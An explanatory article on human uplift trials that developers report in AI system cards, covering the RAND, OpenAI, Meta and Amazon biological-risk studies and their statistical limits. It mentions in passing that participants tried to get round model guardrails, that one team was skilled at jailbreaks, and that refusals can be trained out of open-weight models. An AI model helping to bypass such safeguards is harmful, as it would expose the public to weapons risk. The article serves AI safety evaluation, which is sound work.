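# Human uplift trials in frontier model system cards: what they score and what the scores leave out

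## What a human uplift trial measures and why its outcome is written work

A human uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who do not, on the same task. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Since January 2024, several developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have run these trials on tasks that are steps toward a biological weapon. Many of the results appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to report their safety tests and release decisions.

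Human uplift trials are used in many fields. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies. Six of the studies concerned biology, and the rest covered fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs, and the median study had 110 participants. "Uplift" is a slightly loaded name for what these studies measure, since a model can also leave people no better off, or worse off. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions of the word, including OpenAI's occasional use of it to mean improvement from one model version to the next.

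Developers often test a model alone with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions whose answers the testers already know. This is far cheaper than a human trial. A high benchmark score shows that the model has knowledge, but it does not show whether a person could draw that knowledge out and use it, or whether the person needed the model to get it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made both points in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) and argued for tests that involve real people and compare AI help with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

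That comparison matters because so much dangerous material is already online. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports a trial with GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that public sources held more of it than its researchers had realised. A model that repeats such material may look alarming in a transcript and still add nothing. According to OpenAI, people also often get better answers from a model by rewording questions, catching mistakes and asking for more. A quiz of the model can therefore overstate or understate how much it helps people.

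### The parts of a trial

Would-be attackers do not sign up for trials, so researchers recruit stand-ins and have to guess which traits matter most. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns against convenient choices such as a company's own employees, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with security clearances, who may know far more about the subject. Skill with chatbots also matters. One expert at an AI company, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, expected little uplift in a complete beginner but possibly a good deal in the same person after six months of practice.

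Researchers assign people to groups at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally talented and motivated, and the researchers can attribute a gap in scores to the model. If the groups are small, the stronger people may end up in one of them by chance.

The control group uses only the internet, while the model-assisted group uses the internet and the model. This separation has become harder to enforce because search engines now include AI-written answers in their results and control participants can open a chatbot at home. When they do, the gap between the groups shrinks and the trial understates uplift. Some researchers monitor participants' devices or block websites, and others offer an amnesty afterwards to those who admit using AI. Participants also know which group they are in, so some of any gap may come from what they expect AI to do for them.

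These trials often use a helpful-only model, an unreleased version without the refusals that developers train into their public models. A refusal doesn't show what the model could have contributed. OpenAI gave a helpful-only model to the experts in its GPT-4 trial, and Anthropic has given participants Claude without its safeguards. Another argument for this approach is that users may find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, after its release. A trial of the safeguarded version would then have measured only how well the safeguards worked at the time. A helpful-only trial estimates something closer to the worst case, and the developer has to argue separately that the safeguards will hold.

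Researchers then choose the task, which can cover one narrow step in detail or the whole pathway more coarsely. They cannot cover every pathway, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on those nobody studied. Time limits also shape the task, because a person with an afternoon will use a model differently from one with two months.

The outcome is what the trial measures and compares between groups. When the outcome is written work, graders score it against a rubric, a list of criteria with points. It is good practice to keep graders from knowing which group wrote each answer, especially because the participants know which group they are in. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose who the graders were, how many marked each answer and how closely they agreed.

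The last element is the threshold that turns a result into a decision. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the developer treats a dangerous capability as absent, and a rule-in threshold is a score that counts as strong evidence that the capability is present. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to register these thresholds before seeing the data, so that nobody can change them later. In their hypothetical example report, an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices is one of five warning signs, any three of which raise the model's risk tier. Real thresholds are hard to justify. OpenAI conceded that nobody yet knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

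Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be before declaring uplift. They usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one they found if the model made no difference, and conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. For a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold makes missing real uplift more likely. OpenAI had earlier argued nearly the opposite, on the grounds that standard statistics guard against false alarms, while in a test meant as an early warning, missing real uplift is worse. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and recommends replacing formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies with a rich description of how people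 work with the model.

### Why the outcome is written work

Developers want to know whether someone could make and use a biological weapon with the model's help, but no trial measures that. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop or produce such weapons and requires them to ban the work within their borders, so participants who tried would be breaking the law in most of the world. An ethics board could not approve such a trial either. An accident might harm the participants and people far beyond the laboratory, and a success would teach participants how to make a biological weapon. Written exercises also carry some of this last risk. OpenAI limited the number of participants in its trial partly because every run exposes a new group to more information about biological threats.

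Researchers therefore choose among substitute outcomes. Those closer to the real outcome cost more to measure and carry more risk.

| Outcome | What participants produce | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | Short answers to set questions | Whether they can join the facts into a workable whole |
| Written plans | A plan for the whole path to a weapon | Fine detail, and all physical work |
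| Detailed protocols | Step-by-step laboratory instructions | Whether the writer could carry them out |
| Harmless laboratory stand-ins | Physical work with a benign agent | How closely the benign work resembles the dangerous work |
| Real success | A working weapon | Nothing, but no trial can use it |

Every rung below the top is a proxy outcome, one that researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters. In medicine, for example, a company testing a blood-pressure drug can record patients' blood pressure after a few weeks instead of waiting years to count their strokes. This is reasonable because other studies have found that lowering blood pressure tends to prevent strokes, though a particular drug can still lower blood pressure and do harm in some other way. Researchers can't check proxies for weapons against real attacks in this way, so the link between a plan's score and an attacker's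 chances rests on expert judgement and, at best, on laboratory results with harmless stand-ins.

System cards mostly report results from written tasks. These tasks are safe, and participants can finish them in hours or days. Participants can also choose their own route, whereas a laboratory may be able to equip them for only one technique. But many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found on-paper tasks "highly dubious" as a proxy for realistic threats. Anthropic calls its own text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because they omit factors such as access to materials, the attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing because it is hard to put in writing.

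*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that language models can raise scores through fluency or length, without improving the ability that researchers care about. Written work is especially exposed to this problem because language models easily produce long, orderly text, and participants can hand in details that they do not understand. A rubric that gives points only for correct specifics removes some of the problem. Written scores may also be too low, because a plan reflects only the help the model gave before the participant handed it in, while an attacker with a failed experiment could go back and ask what went wrong. Only laboratory trials can show which error is larger.

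### The RAND study

The precedent for grading written attack plans came from RAND, an American policy research institute. In 2023, RAND ran an exercise in which small teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack. It announced the study in a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (25 January 2024), six days before OpenAI published its own trial.

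Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe a study with a core of 12 three-person teams. The researchers wrote four fictional scenarios, each specifying an attacker's aims and resources, and gave each scenario to three teams. They randomly assigned which team had only the internet and which also had one of two language models, called LLM A and LLM B in the report. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write an operational plan.

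Eight experts then scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws, unworkable) to 9 (flawless, fully achievable). They scored alone at first. Then they met for two days, heard the lowest and the highest scorer of each plan explain themselves, and scored again. The researchers combined the two kinds of score into one number for viability:

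viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This is a geometric mean, so a plan with uneven scores gets a lower result than a balanced plan with the same total. A plan with 3 on both counts gets 3.0, while a plan with 5 on one and 1 on the other gets 2.2. A geometric mean suits the subject because an attack fails if either half fails.

| Teams | Number | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
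|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| LLM A and internet | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| LLM B and internet | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with a model did slightly worse on average, by an amount that chance easily explains. No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" band begins. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan such an attack. They drew on the chat logs as well as the scores. The models had produced some troubling text, but the researchers judged that it generally mirrored what was already on the internet.

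The scores alone support a weaker conclusion. The researchers estimated that a study of this size could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. A team's members seem to have mattered more than its tools. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them had little background in biology or language models and scored 1.25 and 2.12, while the third, whose members were skilled at jailbreaks, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Even that score is poor evidence of uplift, because the team did well mainly by reading the academic literature, and its plan skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

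Refusals also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the search engine, and the study did not include models without guardrails. A null result therefore cannot show whether the model lacked the knowledge or its guardrails blocked the answer. Helpful-only models later made it possible to tell the difference. Real attacks are also too rare to check the scores against. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 involved a biological weapon. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that the RAND and OpenAI findings should not count as conclusive, and RAND's researchers themselves said that their results could not disprove the risk.

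### How a result enters a release decision

System cards present uplift trials as evidence alongside benchmarks, expert opinion and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous output from the model. Developers usually use the trial to rule out a dangerous capability. If the model-assisted group scores below the rule-out threshold, the developer can say that the model lacks that capability and release it with ordinary safeguards. If the group scores higher, the developer can no longer use the trial to argue that the model isn't dangerous, though the result doesn't prove that it is.

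Anthropic reasoned this way when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants with the model had written much better plans than the control group, and the model had improved enough on the company's evaluations that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that it would help people with basic technical backgrounds develop such weapons. Anthropic released it under ASL-3, its safety level for models that might give such help, with automated filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous content. The company described the step as a precaution.

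Readers outside the company have to take much of this on trust. Developers withhold tasks and rubrics for fear of instructing an attacker, and they often leave out harmless details too. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that the cards rarely make clear what participants did, or whether they had a day or a week to do it.

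## January 2024: OpenAI scores written answers from 100 participants

On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The 100 participants worked alone and wrote answers to five set tasks in a single session, whereas RAND's teams had spent seven weeks on a complete plan. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test to detect when a model made information about biological threats noticeably easier to get. The trial covered only known threats because the researchers expected models to speed up access to existing knowledge before they could help anyone devise new threats.

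### Participants, models and tasks

Fifty participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to a control group with internet access and 25 to a group that also had GPT-4. A total of 100 participants is typical of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues later discussed with practitioners, but each comparison in this trial is between two groups of 25.

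The experts used a helpful-only model, which OpenAI calls the research-only GPT-4. The students used the standard model because OpenAI allowed only vetted experts to use the other one. Students spent a fair amount of time trying to get round the standard model's guardrails, and a keyword search found a refusal or a technical error in about 10% of their conversations, compared with about 1% of the experts'. If GPT-4 helped the experts more, the reason could be their knowledge of biology or the fewer refusals, and the trial's design makes it impossible to separate the two. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a later trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the standard model or a research-only model.

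The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. The company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general from their results, or to compare the students with the experts.

Each participant had up to five hours under a proctor's supervision. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones, while a proctor watched their screens. Control participants could use databases, articles, search engines and their own knowledge, but OpenAI would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. Time was not much of a constraint, since the median participant took about three hours and only two of the 100 failed to finish.

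All participants, including the control groups, received training in using language models, with advice on jailbreaks and common errors. McCaslin and colleagues explain that training only the model-assisted group may inflate the gap between the groups, because the training may include some knowledge of the subject. GPT-4 had no tools such as web browsing, which may have made it less useful.

Participants in the model-assisted groups did not have to use the model. A few never did, and a few others used it without opening any websites. OpenAI kept them all in their assigned groups, so the results estimate the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. OpenAI argued that a real attacker might also choose not to use a helpful tool.

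The study divides the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each stage. Participants did all five in random order so that practice would not favour any one task. Each task asked for specific information with a known correct answer, which made a detailed rubric possible.

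### How answers became scores

The trial had five outcomes. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps of the task. Completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps. OpenAI calls these details "tacit" information, but participants could write them down, so the score does not measure practical skill. Innovation measured whether the participant found a new approach, including ones the rubric's writers had not foreseen. Graders scored all three from 1 to 10. The other two outcomes were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty, also from 1 to 10.

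A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in the same part of the rubric, because in practice the early failure would have stopped the work there. If one part had four steps worth a point each, an answer that described only the last three would get no points, while one that described only the first two would get two. This rule ties the score more closely to whether a procedure would work. It also makes scores more erratic, because one omission can lose a participant several points, and a model can restore them all by reminding the participant of the missing step.

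An expert from Gryphon Scientific with a PhD in virology marked the answers. A second outside expert confirmed the marks, and the researchers then checked them with a model. The human graders worked blind, without seeing whether an answer came from the model-assisted group, because their opinions of chatbots could unintentionally make them more generous or harsher towards that group.

Even with the labels hidden, graders might have been able to tell from the style which answers were written with a model's help. Answers from the model-assisted groups tended to be longer, and a grader familiar with ChatGPT might have recognised some of the phrasing. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess which group wrote each answer. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding has worked.

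The second expert confirmed existing marks, which is a weaker check than marking the same answers from scratch. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure from a trial at Amazon. At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used a model, and another expert stepped in when two scores were three or more points apart on an 11-point scale.

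### Results

| Outcome | Experts with GPT-4, compared with control | Students with GPT-4, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Innovation scores were low in every group, possibly because well-known methods were enough for the tasks. On two tasks, magnification and formulation, students with the model scored as well as experts without it.

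OpenAI summed this up as "at most a mild uplift" and said that the effect was too small to be conclusive. In the discussion section, it went a little further and interpreted the results as a sign that the research-only GPT-4 may improve experts' access to information about biological threats. The two statements are compatible, but how much weight each deserves depends on the statistics.

### Fifty tests and a correction

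If a model makes no difference, a test at the usual 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. Researchers divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value must be below 0.5% to count as significant. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms across all the tests at 5% or less, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are related, as they are when the same people do all the tasks.

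OpenAI tested every outcome for each task in each cohort, for a total of 50 comparisons. It used one-sided t-tests, which compare the gap between two averages with the spread of the individual scores and test for a difference in one direction only. No comparison was statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction. A second method, which ranks the scores instead of averaging them, gave the same result.

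According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had tested only that measure, because it would not have had to correct for multiple comparisons.

The total can reach statistical significance when no single task does, because luck on individual tasks partly cancels out. To illustrate with two invented figures, suppose that scores on each task have a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 2 points, and that a participant's scores on different tasks correlate at 0.3. The participants' averages over five tasks then have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. With 25 people per group, a gap of 0.88 points would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.06 on a single task and about 0.01 on the average.

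### What 25 people per group can detect

The power of a trial is its chance of finding an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the smallest true gap that a trial can detect with a given power is approximately

detectable gap, in standard deviations = (a + b) × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group, a depends on the permitted rate of false alarms and b on the desired power. For a one-sided test at 5%, a is 1.64, and for 80% power, b is 0.84. With 25 people per group, √(2/25) is 0.283, so the detectable gap is about 0.70 standard deviations. If the 5% is divided by ten, a rises to 2.58 and the detectable gap to about 0.97.

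The table turns these figures into points on OpenAI's scale, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points.

| False-alarm rate per test | Detectable gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.88 | People needed per group for 80% power at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 points | 46% | 64 |
| 0.5% (5% divided by ten) | 1.9 points | 15% | 121 |

The group size, the one-sided test and the 0.88 come from the study. The 5% starting significance level, the 80% power and the spread of 2 points are assumptions. The division by ten is also an assumption, which counts accuracy on five tasks in two cohorts and ignores the other outcomes. Dividing by all 50 comparisons would raise the detectable gap to 2.2 points. If the spread were 1 point instead of 2, the detectable gaps in the table would shrink to about 0.7 and 1.0.

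On the table's assumptions, a single-task comparison would have missed an effect as large as the experts' average more than half the time. For an observed gap of 0.88 points, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about −0.3 to 2.0 points. That range includes both zero effect and an improvement of a fifth of the scale.

OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. McCaslin and colleagues want developers with small samples to make this kind of statement. The company said cost, time and the danger of spreading sensitive information had limited the number of participants, and it planned to use the data to work out how many it would need next time.

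Small trials are still common, and it is still tempting to read too much into them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two models using 10 people per group. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, so the comparison depends on the other three. The report acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

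### The line at 8 out of 10

Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. If a model lifts a few strong answers from 7 to 10, the mean may hardly change. Lifting weak answers from 2 to 4 also raises the mean, but doesn't bring anyone close to a workable procedure. OpenAI therefore counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. In principle only a 10 meant success, but the researchers thought scores near 10 were also concerning.

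More people reached this threshold with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant under Barnard's exact test, which suits comparisons of two proportions in small groups. For every possible underlying success rate, the test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The largest of these probabilities is the p-value.

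On the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with the model reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 in the control group. If these five people would have reached it in either group, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the model group about 17% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a simpler relative of Barnard's). If the true rates were 16% and 4%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 76 experts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, three times as many as the trial had.

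OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each participant reached the threshold score. The difference in these counts wasn't statistically significant either, although OpenAI described the effect among experts as moderately large. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. At 9 or 10, too few participants qualified on most tasks for the analysis to be useful.

Counting only the participants who score 8 or higher discards most of the information in the scores, because a 7 then counts the same as a 1. There is also no evidence that answers become dangerous at a score of 8. The cutoff is a reasonable way to look for strong answers, but a statistically insignificant result here is even less reassuring than one based on the averages.

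### Marcus's objection and the cost of a miss

Much of the early coverage was calm. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result "good news, sort of". The title of a forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, presented a non-significant result as no effect, although the post itself warned that the study could not detect small effects. Some later readers also got the design wrong. Gupta and colleagues, for example, list the study among evaluations without control groups or randomisation, although it had both.

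In February 2024 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that people should be worried by the results. He objected mainly to OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, which he wrote is meant for studies where researchers make many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one looks interesting. He argued that this study had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would answer it, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, that test gives a significant result. He thought the mistake was probably inadvertent.

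He is right that the correction suits some questions better than others. It is useful for finding the stages at which GPT-4 helps, because that takes several comparisons and one of them could look significant by chance. To find out whether GPT-4 helps at all, researchers can combine the tasks and run one test. That question comes first for a tripwire, and splitting the data into 50 comparisons was a poor way to answer it.

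But the footnote's result is weaker evidence than a single planned test would have given. OpenAI listed five outcomes and did not name total accuracy as the main one. The experts' accuracy gap is also the largest of the four reported for accuracy and completeness, so choosing it after seeing the results amounts to picking the best of several. The remedy is to choose the test in advance, as Marcus recommended for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test without the correction.

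His other statistical argument is less convincing because it treats the five tasks as independent. In the analysis with the line at 8, the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If random assignment happened to put slightly stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task even if GPT-4 didn't help. The probability of getting these five results by chance is therefore higher than 1 in 32.

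Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not said which significance test it used, though the study's appendix names it. His stronger criticism was that a non-significant result does not rule out an effect, particularly with 25 people per group, and that reassuring results for GPT-4 would be weak evidence about GPT-5.

OpenAI had warned that for a tripwire a false negative may be far worse than a false positive, but it still applied the correction. In the example above, moving from a 5% to a 0.5% significance level cuts the rate of false alarms from one in 20 to one in 200, but raises the chance of missing a true gap of 0.88 from roughly 54% to 85%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each error leads to. A false alarm might lead to more testing or a delayed release, while a miss could leave a developer without safeguards that it needs.

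*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defends its 0.5% threshold for novel claims on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That worry is sensible for research that others will build on, but it fits a safety test less well, because the developer may treat the lack of a finding as permission to go ahead.

In a trial at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues kept the Bonferroni correction and also required an improvement of at least 10% of the scale's range before counting any uplift as material. On a scale from 1 to 10, that would be 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 in OpenAI's trial would have narrowly missed. A minimum effect stops a very large trial from raising the alarm over a trivial difference, but it doesn't help a small trial detect a serious one, because the result must still be statistically significant.

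The non-inferiority trial, a method from drug research, fits the purpose better. Researchers first decide how much worse a new drug may be, then accept it only if the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. Applied to uplift, this method would require the developer to show that any harmful effect is small. The GPT-4 trial could not have ruled out a gap of 1 point, for example, because its interval reached up to about 2 points. But the limit would be as hard to justify as any other threshold in these trials.

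### Longer answers and unconnected tasks

Participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details, which OpenAI suggested might explain the gain in completeness. People who search the internet do not always write down every detail they find, even when they think it important. A larger sample would have made the scores more precise, but it would not have shown whether they reflect what participants found or how much of it they wrote down.

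Answer length may therefore be a confounder, meaning that it differs between the groups and affects the score without reflecting the ability the researchers want to measure. For example, two participants might find the same ten details. If the one with a search engine writes down the six that seem most useful and the one with the model pastes in all ten, the model user's answer scores higher, even though both had the same information.

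This problem affects the accuracy score less, because that score depends on key steps and not on the amount of detail. But a longer answer is still more likely to mention every key step, and under the rule about early steps, each omission lowers the score a lot. If length explained the whole increase, we would expect completeness to rise more than accuracy. It did among the students (0.41 against 0.25) but not among the experts (0.82 against 0.88), and in groups this small neither pattern is strong evidence.

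Researchers could learn more from future trials by telling all participants to write down every relevant detail they find, setting the same word limit for both groups, or questioning participants afterwards about their answers. Questioning would also identify people who had copied text without understanding it. Matching answers on length after the trial is riskier, because some answers are long due to information from the model that the participant would never have found alone.

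The design of the tasks limits what the scores can show. To avoid teaching anyone a complete method, OpenAI gave each of the five tasks a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into instructions for a weapon. This was a sensible precaution, and dividing the work into stages showed roughly where the model helped. But no participant wrote an end-to-end plan, so the trial did not test whether people could account for how a choice at one stage limits the next, or notice when two steps don't fit. RAND's experts could judge whether a plan held together, although they had only 15 plans, while OpenAI's graders had about 500 answers to separate tasks.

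An average score over separate stages also doesn't translate easily into a chance of overall success. If an attacker has to get through five independent stages with a 50% chance at each, the chance of getting through all five is about 3%. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the overall chance more than doubles, to about 8%. But if one stage stays close to impossible, the overall chance stays close to zero no matter how much the model helps with the other four. OpenAI's trial didn't test access to a laboratory or practical expertise, which the company suspected were obstacles of this kind.

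## 2024 to 2026: What Meta, OpenAI and other developers reported next

Before releasing its Llama 3 models in July 2024, Meta tested whether they helped people write a complete attack plan. OpenAI had not tested this in its GPT-4 trial. Llama 3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the models and run or retrain them on their own computers. Because Meta could not recall them after release, a mistaken safety judgement would have been hard to correct.

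### Meta's test of Llama 3

Meta put participants in teams of two and gave each team six hours to write an operational plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists four stages the plans had to cover: acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Neither member of a low-skill team had formal training, while both members of a moderate-skill team had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

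The control teams used only the internet. The other teams also used Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and look things up in hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded into the system. GPT-4 had no tools in OpenAI's trial, so Meta's set-up was closer to the way people now use chatbots. But the papers gave the model-assisted teams a further advantage, so if they had done better, Meta could not easily have told whether the model or the papers had helped.

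Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every plan at each of the four stages on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, similar to the two rounds of scoring in the RAND study, and Meta pooled the results into one score per plan.

Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3. The result was the same when it analyzed the two model sizes tested (70 billion and 405 billion parameters) and the chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

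That conclusion is hard to check, because Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores, the gap between the groups or any margin of error. Meta wrote that a preliminary study and a power analysis had shown the sample to be large enough, but that depends on how large an effect it wanted to detect. By the same arithmetic as for OpenAI's trial, ten teams per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, and fifty teams per group a gap of about 0.5. Either sample might count as large enough. The separate results for chemistry and biology add little reassurance, because splitting the teams in half raises the detectable gap by about 40%.

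The pooled score could also hide a large improvement at a single stage. If Llama 3 had improved the plans by two points at one stage and made no difference at the other three, a simple average would have risen by only half a point, although help with that one stage might be what an attacker needed most. Meta did not explain how it combined the scores or report them for each stage.

Meta also did not state whether the teams used a helpful-only version of Llama 3. This omission matters more for an open-weight model than for one on a company's servers, because people who download the model can train the refusals away.

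Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the scenarios and the rubric of the biological and chemical test, but not the number of participants, which would not have helped an attacker. The same paper gives that number for its test of Llama 3 in cyberattacks, in which 62 employees took part, 31 of them experts and 31 novices.

### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o

OpenAI published its next human uplift trial in August 2024, in the *GPT-4o System Card*. The trial included experts and novices and covered the same five stages as the GPT-4 study. OpenAI again wrote the questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific.

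The card presents the results as pass rates in a chart, without defining a pass. OpenAI may have used a cutoff like the 8 out of 10 in its earlier study. The text also leaves out the number of participants, the time they had and any test of statistical significance. A pass rate of 40% could mean 4 people out of 10 or 40 out of 100. With only 10 people in each group, chance could easily account for a gap of 20 percentage points.

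Even the comparison is unclear, because OpenAI lists the internet, GPT-4o and a research-only version of GPT-4o as alternatives without specifying whether people with a model could also use the internet. If they could, the trial measured what the model adds to internet access, which is the usual meaning of uplift. Otherwise, it measured whether the model works better than the internet, and people with both might have done better than either group.

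OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such results, recommended a low risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI does not explain in the card how much the human comparison contributed to that rating. It had also run automated tests, including one on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. GPT-4o scored 69% on that test when OpenAI used the most common of its ten answers to each question.

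### Answers without a human user

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach a "High" risk rating in biology soon, according to Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). The company worried about "novice uplift", meaning that the models could help people with little scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons. Heidecke was more concerned about threats that experts already know how to produce than about new ones.

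In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology as a precaution. The rating therefore does not measure how much novices had improved. A company can reasonably add safeguards before it has proof of danger, but only a test with human participants can directly support a claim of novice uplift.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published in August with two open-weight models, describes a different kind of test, in which the models themselves answered similar questions. The questions covered the same five stages, and Gryphon Scientific had again helped to write them. A version of o1-preview without its safety measures graded the answers for accuracy. OpenAI compared its grades with a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted both the rubric and the grader.

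OpenAI found that the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss, and the competing models it tested, seemed able to bring together information for all five stages. The tests included versions of gpt-oss that had gone through adversarial fine-tuning, extra training of the kind an attacker might use on a downloaded model. This addresses a weakness in Meta's account of Llama 3. The comparison between companies is uneven because OpenAI's models could browse the web, while the Chinese models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 could not.

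An automated test like this has no control group. If a model scores 80%, the test doesn't show what a novice would have scored with a search engine, and improving the grader wouldn't change that.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), Amazon's first report of this kind, blurs the same distinction. It lists "uplift studies" among its methods, but for biology, the firm Nemesys Insights put 120 questions to the model and three experts scored each response. The biology evaluation did not compare people who had the model with people who did not.

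Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 questions directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold for biological threats.

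In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026), OpenAI promised to test capabilities and safeguards, run "operational pilots with domain experts" and measure real-world effects. The company wrote that its own evaluations had already shown that advanced models can meaningfully help with biology workflows. The plan contains no results from a human trial, and the pilots concern defensive work by experts, so they would not show how much models help novices.

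### One developer in seven

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, listed which of seven developers had reported human uplift trials. It gave one for Anthropic and "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

As a complete history, this would be wrong about OpenAI and about Meta, which had reported its Llama 3 test a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that the institute looked only at each company's newest models. By then Meta had released Llama 4, and OpenAI had released o3. The Anthropic entry also fits this explanation, because it counts the trial for Claude Opus 4 but not those Anthropic published in February for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the indicator has no stated rule for which models to include, so this is an inference.

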